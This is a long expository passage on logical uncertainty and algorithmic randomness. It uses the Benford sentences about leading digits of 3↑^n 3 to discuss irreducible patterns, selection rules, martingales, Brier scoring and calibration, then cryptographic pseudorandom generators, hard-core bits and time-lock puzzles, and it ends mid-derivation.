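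Champernowne's constant, which lists the whole numbers in order, illustrates his complaint. The constant is normal in base 10, so "the nth digit is a 7" is true for a tenth of all n. A program can work out which whole number covers position n, and accept n if position n holds that number's last digit and the digit is 7. It accepts the positions of the final digits of 7, 17, 27 and so on, so every claim it selects is true. If the program is 2,000 bits long and c is 1, the bound falls below the deviation of 0.9 after about 14 million selections. A larger c delays this but does not prevent it. The digits of Champernowne's constant are therefore not an irreducible pattern for any time bound that allows a few divisions. Recent work, such as *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026), still treats normality as a weak form of randomness.

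An irreducible pattern need not be normal either. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write each result twice, heads, tails, tails becomes HHTTTT. The block HH then has frequency 3/8 instead of the 1/4 that normality requires. A rule that uses only positions gains nothing from the repetition, and the share of heads among the terms it selects still converges to 1/2 at the required rate, with a somewhat larger c. The definition therefore requires only that a sentence's position give no quick clue to its truth, not that truth values be independent of one another, as coin tosses are.

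### Church's computable rules

Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that collectives exist for any countable family of rules and any p. Bienvenu and Shen explain the idea for finitely many rules and p = 1/2. With two rules, every position falls into one of four classes, depending on which of the rules accept it. The sequence is built so that the terms within each class alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Each rule selects a union of classes, so half of the terms it selects are 1s.

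In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, proposed a natural countable family, the selection rules that an algorithm can compute. A gambler or scientist cannot use a rule to make predictions without a way to compute it. Church also pointed out that no computable sequence is random with respect to these rules, because an algorithm that computes the terms can pick out just the 1s.

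That consequence makes the definition useless for logical uncertainty. With unlimited time, a program can compute the truth value of every Benford sentence, so a computable rule can select exactly the true ones. The same holds for the digits of pi. Such sequences can count as patternless only if the rules' running time is limited.

Church suggested looking at weaker definitions, including one in which the rules must be primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. These rules closely match the time limits of the Benford test. For large enough inputs, a program can compute any primitive recursive function in at most 3↑^k N steps for some fixed k, and any function that a program can compute within such a limit is primitive recursive. Church noted that Wald's method gives an explicit, computable sequence that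 is random with respect to all primitive recursive rules, but nobody has shown that the Benford sentences produce such a sequence.

Bienvenu and Shen speculate that von Mises himself was thinking of sequences that satisfy the second axiom only for simple rules. They quote his remark that the fifth decimal places in a table of the logarithms of 1 to 10,000 look roughly like a collective, although anyone can compute them. Andrei Kolmogorov stated clearly in 1963 that, in a large finite population, the frequency of a property can be nearly the same in every large part that a simple enough rule selects, since there are not many simple rules. The quantity k(W) has the same purpose in the bound of Garrabrant and colleagues.

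### Ville's objection

In 1939 Jean Ville showed that frequencies along selected subsequences don't fully characterise coin tossing. For any countable family of selection rules, he constructed a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s tends to one half along every infinite selected subsequence, but no initial segment of the full sequence has more 1s than 0s. In fair coin tosses, the lead changes infinitely often with probability 1. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, by Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, gives a shorter construction with a stronger result. For every ε > 0, it keeps the number of 1s among the first n selected terms within a constant times n^ε of n/2, where the constant depends on the rule, whereas for coin tosses the number of 1s differs from n/2 by about √n.

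Ville proposed to replace selection rules with betting strategies. A gambler starts with a fixed sum, may stake any part of it on the next term at even odds, and may never go into debt. If m(x) is the gambler's capital after the results x, then

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2,

because the possible gain equals the possible loss. Ville called such a function a martingale, and it beats a sequence if the capital grows without limit.

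A martingale can beat any sequence in which the 1s never lead. If the lead of the 0s tends to infinity, a small fixed stake on 0 at every step is enough, since the winnings rise and fall with the lead. Otherwise, there is a smallest lead d that occurs infinitely often, and after some time the lead never falls below d. Whenever the lead equals d after that time, the next term must be a 0, so the gambler can bet on it without risk. The gambler does not know d or the time in advance, but can divide the starting capital among strategies for all the possible values, one of which will win.

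Ville's objection applies to irreducible patterns too, since their definition limits the size of a deviation but not its direction. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but records tails without tossing whenever heads and tails are level. Heads will never lead, but only about 80 of the first 10,000 results are forced, which lowers the expected share of heads from 50% to 49.6%. This is well within the bound, and the effect keeps shrinking like 1/√m, so the results still form an irreducible pattern with probability 1/2. A gambler who watched the results could profit by betting on tails whenever the count was level, and one of Church's selection rules could pick out the same results. A rule based only on positions could not, because it doesn't use the earlier results.

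For the generalized Benford test, this weakness is harmless and even useful. If the sentences are hard, a forecaster short of time does not know the answers to the earlier ones, so it could not follow the gambler's strategy. The weakness also lets more sets count as irreducible patterns, and a program must reach the right probability on all of them to pass the test.

### Testers with limited time

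Claus-Peter Schnorr combined martingales with time limits around 1970. *Randomness, pseudorandomness and models of arithmetic* (2012) follows Schnorr in calling a sequence P-random if no martingale computable in polynomial time beats it. Computable sequences can be P-random, provided that computing them takes long enough. Ker-I Ko's *On the notion of infinite pseudorandom sequences* (1986) compared three polynomial-time definitions, based on measure, compressibility and von Mises's collectives. Ko proved that the definition based on collectives was the weakest. Ko also found a sequence that is computable in double exponential time and pseudorandom for polynomial-time testers.

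In *Randomness and Complexity*, Wang (1996) attributes part of the weakness of Ko's collectives to their being tested only against programs that predict every term. Changing the terms in positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on to 0 in a sequence that passes leaves any predictor's overall success rate at one half, because these positions are so rare. The altered sequence therefore passes too, even though infinitely many of its terms are now obvious. The exception for powers of 10 in the Ackermann version of the Benford test was just as rare. Klaus Ambos-Spies and colleagues, including Wang, closed the gap by letting the predictor abstain, which is equivalent to using selection rules. A rule that selects only the positions that are powers of two then finds only 0s. Wang also proved that every P-random sequence obeys the law of the iterated logarithm, so Ville's one-sided sequences are not P-random.

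An older definition by Robert Wilber is closer to irreducible patterns in the information it allows a test to use. *Sub-computable Bounded Pseudo-Randomness* describes it as calling a set of whole numbers random if every set that a program can recognise in polynomial time agrees with it on half of all numbers. The test can use only the number itself, as a selection rule can use only the sentence. But the test must predict every case, and Wang notes that some sets that pass have infinite subsets that are easy to recognise.

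Most of this work assumes a fair coin, as did Jack Lutz's original 1992 theory of resource-bounded measure. *Resource-Bounded Measure* (Lutz, 2011) extends the theory to coins with any computable bias, even one that changes from toss to toss. Only the gambler's odds change. For a coin that comes up "true" with probability log10(2), a winning one-dollar bet at fair odds returns $3.32 on "true" and $1.43 on "false". Complexity theorists still use Lutz's framework, as in *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025).

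Garrabrant and colleagues explain in a footnote that they wrote their own definition because the theory of algorithmic randomness mostly allows all computable tests and focuses on p = 1/2. Ko had already dropped the first assumption, and Lutz had dropped both. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect that any reasonable definition drawn from that theory would imply theirs. This is plausible because their definition requires less. Schnorr's martingales receive all the earlier terms, whereas W receives only N, much as the testers of cryptographic pseudorandom generators receive only a position. W could try to recompute earlier answers, but in the Benford test it has time for only the first few.

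### Whether the Benford sentences qualify

Garrabrant and colleagues assume, without proof, that the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2). A proof would have to rule out every fast program, including any that computes the first digits by an undiscovered shortcut.

A theorem about the digits could refute the assumption. For example, if someone proved that 3↑^n 3 begins with a 1 whenever n is a multiple of 5, the rule that selects those n would yield a 100% share of leading 1s. The assumption would also be false if the overall share tended to a number other than log10(2), or had no limit. It could fail even if the share tended to log10(2) on every selection, because a deviation that shrank only like 1/m^(1/4) would eventually exceed the bound for any c. In that case log10(2) would still be the natural probability to give, but a program that passes the generalized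 test would no longer be guaranteed to pass the Benford test.

Direct calculation cannot settle the matter, because any finite list of first digits is consistent with the claim if c is large enough. A refutation would have to concern infinitely many n.

In the 2016 version of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the conjecture about first digits likely but not too important, since any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys Benford's law could replace 3↑^n 3. But a replacement would also need first digits that no fast rule can predict, and this would again have to be assumed or proved. For example, the numbers 3^n × 10^(3↑^n 3) grow even faster than 3↑^n 3 and provably obey Benford's law, but each has the same first digit as 3^n, which is easy to compute.

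## Why the long-run frequency is the best probability to give

Garrabrant and colleagues call log10(2) the only reasonable quick answer to the question whether 3↑^n 3 begins with a 1. If the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern, scoring the answers supports this. In the long run, no fast forecaster can keep its average Brier score below that of one that always answers log10(2). The argument works for any irreducible pattern with probability p:

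1. On every infinite subset that a fast selection rule can pick out, the share of true sentences tends to p.
2. The questions to which a fast forecaster answers q form such a subset, because a rule can run the forecaster and accept a question whenever the answer is q.
3. If a share f of these sentences is true, answering q costs f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² on average, which equals f(1 − f) + (q − f)². Since f tends to p, the cost tends to p(1 − p) + (q − p)².
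4. The term p(1 − p) is the same for every forecaster, and (q − p)² is zero only if q = p. So no fast forecaster does lastingly better than the constant answer p.

For the Benford sentences, p(1 − p) is about 0.2104.

| Answer to every question | Cost above the floor | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| log10(2) | 0 | 0.2104 |
| 1/9 | 0.0361 | 0.2465 |
| 1/2 | 0.0396 | 0.2500 |
| 0 | 0.0906 | 0.3010 |
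| 1 | 0.4886 | 0.6990 |

Varying the answers doesn't help either. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.2 for half the questions and 0.4 for the rest has an average forecast close to the long-run frequency, but their average loss is about 0.01 above the minimum.

The result depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, always answering 0 would give an average penalty of 0.301 and always answering 0.301 would give 0.421, so a forecaster would do best by giving every sentence probability 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true frequency. Betting leads to the same answer. If someone sold, for a ninth of a dollar each, tickets that pay one dollar if a given Benford sentence is true, a buyer of all the tickets would gain an average of about 19 cents per ticket. Yuan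 uses this kind of repeated profit to explain why a forecaster should settle on 1/10 for distant digits of pi.

### One in nine and other even splits

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probability it gives to a first digit of 1 depends on how we list the possibilities. It is 1/9 if we list the nine possible digits, 1/2 if we list only "a 1" and "not a 1", and 0.301 if we spread probability evenly over the fractional part of the number's logarithm.

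For ordinary powers of 3, we can rule out a share of 1/9 for each leading digit without using logarithms. Tripling every number in the list 3, 9, 27, ... gives the same list without its first term, so tripling cannot change the long-run share of any leading digit. But every number that begins with a 4 or a 5 begins with a 1 after tripling, as 4 becomes 12 and 5 becomes 15. If each digit had a share of 1/9, at least 2/9 of the tripled numbers would begin with a 1. An even spread of the logarithms' fractional parts is consistent with tripling, which shifts each one by 0.477, wrapping around at 1, and so keeps the spread even.

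The answer 1/2 has a different fault, which is that it leads to inconsistent probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes an estimator that places any unknown quantity halfway between its proven bounds, and calls it "extremely unreasonable". If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, this estimator gives 1/2 to every unsettled claim. Its answers for the nine claims "the first digit is 1" to "the first digit is 9" add up to 4.5, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the claims is true.

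### How long a lead can last

An answer of 0.4 beats 0.301 as long as the observed share of true sentences stays above 0.35, halfway between the two. The definition of an irreducible pattern limits how long this can last, but the limit can be very large. If the rule that picks out a forecaster's answers of 0.4 is 2,000 bits long and c is 1, the lead could last for about five billion such answers.

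Step 2 yields no infinite subset if a forecaster never gives the same answer twice, as with one that answers 0.4 + 1/N. We can fix this by sorting answers into bands of width 0.01 and letting a rule select all the questions whose answers fall in the same band. Varying its answers within a band could then gain the forecaster at most 0.0042 per question over the constant p in the long run. Narrower bands reduce this limit in proportion, so the forecaster gains nothing over p in the long run.

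The time limits also differ, because the Benford test allows a forecaster N⁴ log T(N) times as many steps as a selection rule gets. If a forecaster uses all of them, no rule can run it within its own limit, and step 2 fails. To cover such forecasters, we must assume that the pattern stays irreducible under a larger time bound. For the Benford sentences, this adds little to our existing assumptions, since nobody knows a way to find the first digits within any bound of the form 3↑^k N.

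### From a long run to one number

Nothing in the scoring argument singles out 3↑↑↑3, and a lucky guesser who answered 0 or 1 would beat log10(2) on that question.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is already 0 or 1. No one could distinguish the two worlds from weather records, and a forecaster who cannot see God's choices has no better answer than 1/2 in either. The first digits are already determined, like the weather in the second world, but anyone with enough computing time could work them out.

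Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) applies Bruno de Finetti's notion of exchangeability to explain when someone may use a group's frequency as the probability of a single case. Outcomes are exchangeable for a person whose probabilities do not depend on their order, so that every arrangement of four heads and three tails is equally probable. De Finetti proved that such a person is certain that a limiting frequency exists and, on learning it, would give it as the probability of each case. The cases need not be alike. Dawid's example is the exam results of students who differ in ability, where the forecaster cannot tell the strong students from the weak.

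A reasoner with too little time to find differences between Benford sentences that bear on their first digits is in much the same position. This is only an analogy, because de Finetti's theorem applies to people with coherent probabilities, and a coherent person already knows every first digit.

### Which group to count in

Even with this licence, the reasoner has to choose a group, and 3↑↑↑3 belongs to many.

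| Group containing 3↑↑↑3 | Share that begins with a 1 |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers up to x | Keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as x grows |
| Powers of 3 | 30.1% |
| Powers of 3 with an odd exponent | 30.1% |
| Numbers of the form 3↑^n 3 | 30.1% by assumption |
| 3↑↑↑3 alone | 0% or 100% |

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Roth and colleagues illustrate it with a life insurer who wants the probability that a woman named Alice will die within a year. The death rate depends on whether the insurer groups her by age, blood pressure, job or marital status, and a group that matches her in every respect has too few members to estimate a rate from. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that no single group is right, and that a forecaster decides which sets calibration matters on and picks a method that is calibrated on those.

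For a reasoner short of time, the natural reference classes are the infinite sets of sentences that a fast rule can select. In an irreducible pattern, all these sets have the same long-run frequency of true sentences, so it makes no difference which one the reasoner uses. A fast rule can also select only the sentence about 3↑↑↑3, but the definition of an irreducible pattern allows any frequency of true sentences in so small a set. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues described their method as a search for a simple reference class that passes tests for pseudorandomness, because a different class is unlikely to give a better prediction than one that passes.

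There may be a better class that no one has found. Suppose again that someone proved that 3↑^n 3 begins with a 1 whenever n is a multiple of 5. If the overall share of numbers beginning with a 1 stayed at 30.1%, the share among the remaining n would be 12.6%. A forecaster who gave probability 1 for multiples of 5 and 0.126 otherwise would have an average Brier score of 0.088 instead of 0.210. Until such a proof appears, the forecaster has no way to choose these probabilities over countless others.

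Nobody can verify by counting that the pattern is irreducible, but a mistake about it need not worsen the score much. If the true long-run frequency were 25%, answering 0.301 instead of 0.25 would raise the expected Brier score by only 0.0026 per question. Someone who doubts the assumption can minimize their expected Brier score by averaging the possible frequencies, weighted by how probable they think each one is. With 90% confidence in Benford's law and 10% in equally frequent digits, this average is 0.282. A program whose answers reflected such doubts for every n would fail the Benford test, even if the doubts were reasonable.

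### Why two calibrated forecasters must agree

Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that calibration over all the questions together is only a minimal requirement. Calibration has to hold on many subsequences at once to single out one set of forecasts. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts that are calibrated in this way must agree in the limit.

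In Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, a forecasting system gives a probability for each event after seeing the outcomes of the earlier ones. A selection rule picks out some of the events, and may use those earlier outcomes and the current forecast to do so. The system is computably calibrated on a sequence if, in every infinite subsequence that a computable rule selects, the difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happen tends to zero. By the theorem, if two computable systems are both computably calibrated on the same sequence, the difference between their forecasts tends to zero.

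The proof uses, for any small ε, a rule that selects the events on which one system's forecast exceeds the other's by more than ε. This rule is computable because a program can compute both forecasts. If it selected infinitely many events, the two systems' average forecasts on those events would both have to approach the share that occur, but the averages would always differ by more than ε. This is impossible, so the rule selects only finitely many events.

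Any two calibrated systems must agree, but a calibrated system may not exist. Belot recounts that any forecaster is defeated if it snows exactly on the days when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. Foster and Vohra likewise note in *Asymptotic Calibration* that for any forecaster who isn't allowed to randomise, some sequence of outcomes defeats them. Belot proved that sequences that are typical in the topological sense defeat every computable forecasting system. The first digits of 3↑^n 3 don't depend on the forecasts, and a calibrated system does exist for them, because a program with unlimited time can compute each digit and give a probability of 0 or 1.

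By Dawid's theorem, every other computably calibrated system must then also approach 0 and 1 on these sentences. Without a time limit, calibration therefore again demands omniscience, and Savage's complaint that the theory leaves out the effort of thinking still applies. But the same proof works if we allow only fast selection rules. On an irreducible pattern, the constant forecast p is calibrated on every infinite subset that such a rule selects. Any other forecaster that is calibrated on all these subsets must approach p, provided that the rules can run it within their time limit. This is what the generalized Benford test requires, and the proof doesn't use a scoring rule. Dawid held that the agreed forecasts are objective only relative to the information that the forecasters take into account, and here they are also relative to the time limit.

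As Roth and colleagues point out, Dawid's result allows two forecasters to disagree substantially on any finite set of data. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, describes a betting method that does work on finite sets. A sceptic starts with one dollar against each forecaster and bets at that forecaster's own odds. Suppose one always answers 0.301 and the other 1/9. The sceptic can choose the stakes to get these results:

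| Outcome | Money bet against 0.301 is multiplied by | Money bet against 1/9 is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence true | 0.63 | 1.69 |
| Sentence false | 1.16 | 0.91 |

The product of the two sums grows by 6% with each question, whatever the answer. After 100 questions it is about 351, so at least one of the dollars has grown to $18 or more, which discredits the forecaster on the losing side. The sceptic needs no assumption about the digits, but someone has to settle the bets, and nobody can settle bets on the Benford sentences after the first two.

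### An estimate that uses no past answers

The first two numbers in the Benford test do not begin with a 1, so the figure of 30.1% comes from reasoning about logarithms rather than from past answers. Christiano and colleagues study this kind of reasoning. Their central rule is the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and we revise the estimate if we notice a connection.

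Twin primes illustrate the rule. If a number x near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2, then treating the two as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime. This predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same starting estimate fails completely for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even.

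A similar argument applies to the Benford sentences. The first digit of 3↑^n 3 depends on the base-3 digits of log10(3) after a very distant place. We know of no connection between that place and the digits that follow it, so by default we treat these digits as independent, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely. The fractional part of the number's logarithm is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability of a leading 1 is log10(2). For a single Benford sentence, this default estimate equals the assumed long-run frequency.

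Benford sentences can differ from independent coin tosses in how often combinations of them are true. By default, a reasoner treats two neighbouring sentences as independent and gives probability 0.301², about 9.1%, to both being true. Irreducibility does not guarantee this independence. If the truth values came in identical pairs, as if each coin toss were written down twice, about 19.6% of neighbouring pairs would be true together. A reasoner could learn of the repetition only from past answers or from an argument that explained it.

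The default estimate also applies when there is no series of similar questions whose answers can be counted. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256-bit outputs, return all zeros. If each of the 2^256 inputs has an independent 1 in 2^256 chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

Past answers and the default estimate can also conflict. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of infinitely many solutions, with about three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Someone who goes by past answers would begin to doubt that there are any solutions, but the default estimate for larger numbers stays the same until an argument changes it. One such argument uses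 a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. A closer analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so because there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

Christiano and colleagues accept that the record of past answers should eventually outweigh an argument. If twin primes stopped appearing, a sensible person would at some point stop betting on them, even without an explanation. But they criticise earlier work on logical uncertainty, including that of Garrabrant and colleagues, for concentrating on learning from past answers. Such a reasoner would not respond to the argument about twin primes on first seeing it, and would trust arguments of that kind only after their predictions had proved accurate.

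They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as never contradicting a proof it has seen, but their own approach was incomplete because they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further property, that an estimator's current answer should equal its current estimate of the answer it will give after seeing more arguments. Someone who now gives a Benford sentence a probability of 0.301 may expect a new argument to change that figure, but should not expect it to raise the figure on average.

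People sometimes find a regularity by counting long before anyone can explain it. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Christiano and colleagues put the share of points at which remainder 3 leads at more than 99%, measured on a logarithmic scale, though by default we might give each group an even chance of being ahead at a given point. Mathematicians explained this many decades after Chebyshev. The expected even balance holds for primes and their powers counted together, and the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so the primes themselves must lean towards 3.

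The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* treats this bias as support for the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. If Gowers is right, a large and lasting gap between the default estimate and the observed frequency suggests that the reasoner has missed a connection.

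## Cryptographic pseudorandomness and the hardness assumptions it rests on

Cryptographers also need bits that no fast program can predict. Two computers that exchange a long encrypted message may need millions of such bits but share a secret key of only a few hundred, so they use a fast program to stretch the key. If no efficient test can distinguish the stretched string from coin tosses, the program is a pseudorandom generator. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but cryptographers have studied the assumption that they do for more than forty years. Under this assumption, an examiner can also write questions for bounded reasoners and know the answers in advance, unlike with the first digit of 3↑↑↑3.

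### Generators and next-bit prediction

A generator G takes a seed of n random bits and returns a longer string of ℓ bits. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. A tester D is another polynomial-time program, which reads an ℓ-bit string and accepts or rejects it. G is pseudorandom if, for every D, the tester's advantage

|P(D accepts G's output) − P(D accepts ℓ coin tosses)|

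is negligible. A quantity is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power.

Andrew Yao proposed this definition in 1982. In the same year, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed another, which requires only that no polynomial-time program, given the first i − 1 bits of the output, can guess bit i with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. Yao proved the two definitions equivalent.

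A predictor is easily turned into a tester that accepts a string if the predictor guesses bit i correctly, which happens exactly half the time for coin tosses. Turning a tester into a predictor takes a hybrid argument. Suppose a tester D is more likely by ε to accept the generator's output than to accept coin tosses. Let p_i be the probability that D accepts a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin tosses. The ℓ differences p_i − p_(i−1) add up to p_ℓ − p_0 = ε, so at least one of them is ε/ℓ or more.

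To predict bit i from the bits before it, toss a coin for bit i and for every later bit, and run D on the result. If D accepts, guess the value that the coin gave for bit i, and otherwise guess the opposite. When the coin gives the true value, D accepts with probability p_i. When it gives the wrong value, D accepts with some probability w, and p_(i−1) is the average of p_i and w. The guess is therefore right with probability

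(p_i + 1 − w)/2 = 1/2 + p_i − p_(i−1) ≥ 1/2 + ε/ℓ.

If a tester accepts 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit outputs and 50% of random strings, some bit is predictable with probability at least 0.5001. The 0.0001 advantage over guessing is ε/ℓ, where ε is the difference between the two acceptance rates and ℓ is the output length. Because ℓ is at most a power of n, ε/ℓ is negligible only if ε is.

The limit on the tester's running time is essential. A generator that stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits has at most 2^n outputs among the 2^(2n) strings of that length. A tester with enough time can try every seed and accept only the strings that some seed produces, so it would accept every output and almost no random strings. If P equalled NP, meaning that every question whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly could also be answered quickly, a polynomial-time tester could do the same. A proof that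 pseudorandom generators exist would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

### A random seed against one fixed sequence

No single string is pseudorandom in Yao's sense, because a tester can have that string written into it. When the seed is random, such a tester has only a negligible advantage, because it recognises just one of very many possible outputs. The truth values in a pattern are fixed, so Garrabrant and colleagues had no seed to average over when they defined irreducible patterns. To account for programs with the answers written into them, they allowed longer programs a larger deviation.

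The definition of an irreducible pattern also allows some small biases that Yao's definition rules out. Suppose the ith bit of a sequence is 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(10√i), independently of the others. The bias is 0.1 at the first bit and 0.001 at the ten-thousandth. Over any m selected positions, it shifts the expected share of 1s by at most 1/(5√m), which fits within the bound for an irreducible pattern with probability 1/2. A generator whose output had this bias would fail Yao's definition, because always guessing 1 for the last of ℓ bits would give an advantage of 1/(10√ℓ), which is not negligible.

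Pseudorandom generators produce 0s and 1s about equally often, but the Benford test needs events with probability log10(2), or about 30.10%. A test designer can approximate this by reading ten bits as a number from 0 to 1,023 and counting the event as true if the number is below 308. If the bits were truly random, the event would be true 30.08% of the time. Longer blocks can bring the probability arbitrarily close to log10(2).

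### Why the question must not contain the seed

To test logical uncertainty with a generator G, a question about its output must have a definite answer that the forecaster has no quick way to compute. If the question is whether "bit 500 of G(0110…1) is a 1", with the whole seed written out, a polynomial-time forecaster can run G and read off the bit. The next-bit predictor was uncertain only because it lacked the seed. Without a specified seed, however, "bit 500 of G's output is a 1" is neither true nor false.

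Whether a prediction method counts as quick depends on how we measure the forecaster's running time. Cryptographers measure it against the length of the question, while the Benford test uses the question's number N in the list of all sentences, which grows exponentially with length. A sentence that contains an arbitrary 100-bit string typically has a number above 2^100, so a program with N² steps could try all 2^100 possible inputs and spend 2^100 steps on each. Questions that hide a short secret can therefore test only forecasters whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. For forecasters with N² steps or more, the calculation that determines the answer must itself be too long to run.

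### Hard-core bits

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute it, but any polynomial-time program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces f(x). If each n-bit string is also the output of exactly one n-bit input, f is a one-way permutation.

Powers of 3 provide a small model of one. The remainders of 3^1, 3^2, … 3^16 on division by 17 are

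3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2, 6, 1,

which contains every number from 1 to 16 once. Here anyone can look up that 11 comes from x = 7. With a suitably chosen prime of several hundred digits in place of 17, computing the remainder takes a few thousand multiplications, while nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to get back to x. A large quantum computer could do it efficiently. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains, most public-key encryption in use has the same weakness, and all of it rests on the unproven assumption that some operations are easier to do than to undo.

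Even if x is hard to find, some facts about it may be easy to compute. For example, we can learn whether the x for which f(x) = 11 is odd by raising 11 to the power 8 modulo 17. The result is 1 for every even x and 16 for every odd x. Here it is 16, so x is odd. Because this check is easy, "x is odd" would be a poor test question. Blum and Micali proved that "x is in the lower half of its range" is a good one if finding x is hard. The answer is then a hard-core bit, meaning that no efficient program can guess it from f(x) much better than chance.

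In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a hard-core bit that works for every one-way function. Their construction publishes a second random string r, as long as x, together with f(x). The bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the places where r has a 1. For example, if x = 1011 and r = 0110, r has 1s in the second and third places, where x has 0 and 1, so the bit is 1.

Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could guess this bit noticeably better than chance could also find x. If the guesser is always right, its answer for the string r with a single 1 in place i is bit i of x. If the guesser is right for 90% of the strings r, we pick a random r and get its guesses for r and for r with the ith place flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when bit i of x is 1. Both guesses are right for at least 80% of the choices of r, so a majority vote over many choices almost certainly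 gives the correct value of bit i.

This fails when the guesser is right only 51% of the time, because two guesses in a row may both be unreliable. We can avoid asking the first question by choosing k random strings and trying all 2^k possible combinations of answers for them. For the correct combination, adding the strings together in different groups gives 2^k − 1 strings whose answers we know without asking, so we need the guesser only for the flipped strings. If k grows like the logarithm of n, there are enough strings for a reliable vote and the number of combinations stays polynomial. We recognise the correct x by computing f(x).

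The resulting test question is whether the x with f(x) = y has an odd number of 1s in the places marked by r, with f, y and r written out. An exhaustive search would decide this, so the statement is either provable or refutable. The examiner knows the answer because they pick x first. Since f is a permutation, only one x satisfies f(x) = y, so the question has only one answer.

Hard-core bits also yield a generator, which starts from x, applies a one-way permutation repeatedly, and outputs one hard-core bit at each step. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that a pseudorandom generator can be built from any one-way function, not only from a permutation. Conversely, a generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function, so pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

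### Calculations longer than the time limit

The other way to keep the answer from a forecaster is to ask for the result of a long calculation, with none of the inputs hidden. One such question is whether the last bit is a 1 after applying the hash function SHA-256 ten million times, starting from a string of zeros. An ordinary computer can work this out in a few seconds at most. A forecaster that has to reply within a hundredth of a second can finish only a small part of the calculation, and extra processors don't help, because each round starts from the result of the previous one. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the forecaster should assign probability 1/2 to the bit being a 1.

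This test is practical but not asymptotic. SHA-256 has only 2^256 possible outputs, so the sequence of results must repeat, and a forecaster whose time limit grows with N would eventually have time to compute the whole cycle. In an asymptotic version, the strings must get longer from question to question, and the number of rounds must grow faster than the time limit.

That alone does not rule out a shortcut. But for any time limit, some sequences provably have no shortcut that runs within it. Wald's method of balancing the selections, which Church applied to primitive recursive rules, produces such sequences, but computing them takes longer than the limit allows. Unlike hard-core bits, these sequences require no unproved assumption.

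The examiner doesn't always have to do the long calculation. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed puzzles in which the solver starts from 2 and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by M, the product of two secret primes. For M = 253 and t = 10, the results are

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 also knows that exponents can be reduced modulo 10 × 22 = 220. Ten squarings give 2^1024, and 1,024 leaves remainder 144 when divided by 220, so 2^144 has the same remainder modulo 253, which is 71. This shortcut saves little for t = 10 but remains quick when t is in the trillions. Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings in 1999 and could compute its answer at once. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it by direct squaring in 2019 after about three and a half years. These puzzles fail against a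 forecaster with N² steps, because N is larger than M and the forecaster has time to find the factors.

### From a Brier score to a guess

An examiner who knows the answers can score a forecaster, and a forecaster that scores well enough would break the hardness assumption. On a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a forecaster that always forecasts 1/2 has a Brier score of 1/4. Suppose another forecaster's average score is 1/4 − δ. We can turn its forecasts into guesses by guessing 1 with probability q whenever it forecasts q.

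Let e be the distance between the forecast and the true bit. The guess is right with probability 1 − e. Because (e − 1/2)² cannot be negative, e is at most e² + 1/4. The average of e² is the Brier score, so

average of e ≤ (1/4 − δ) + 1/4 = 1/2 − δ,

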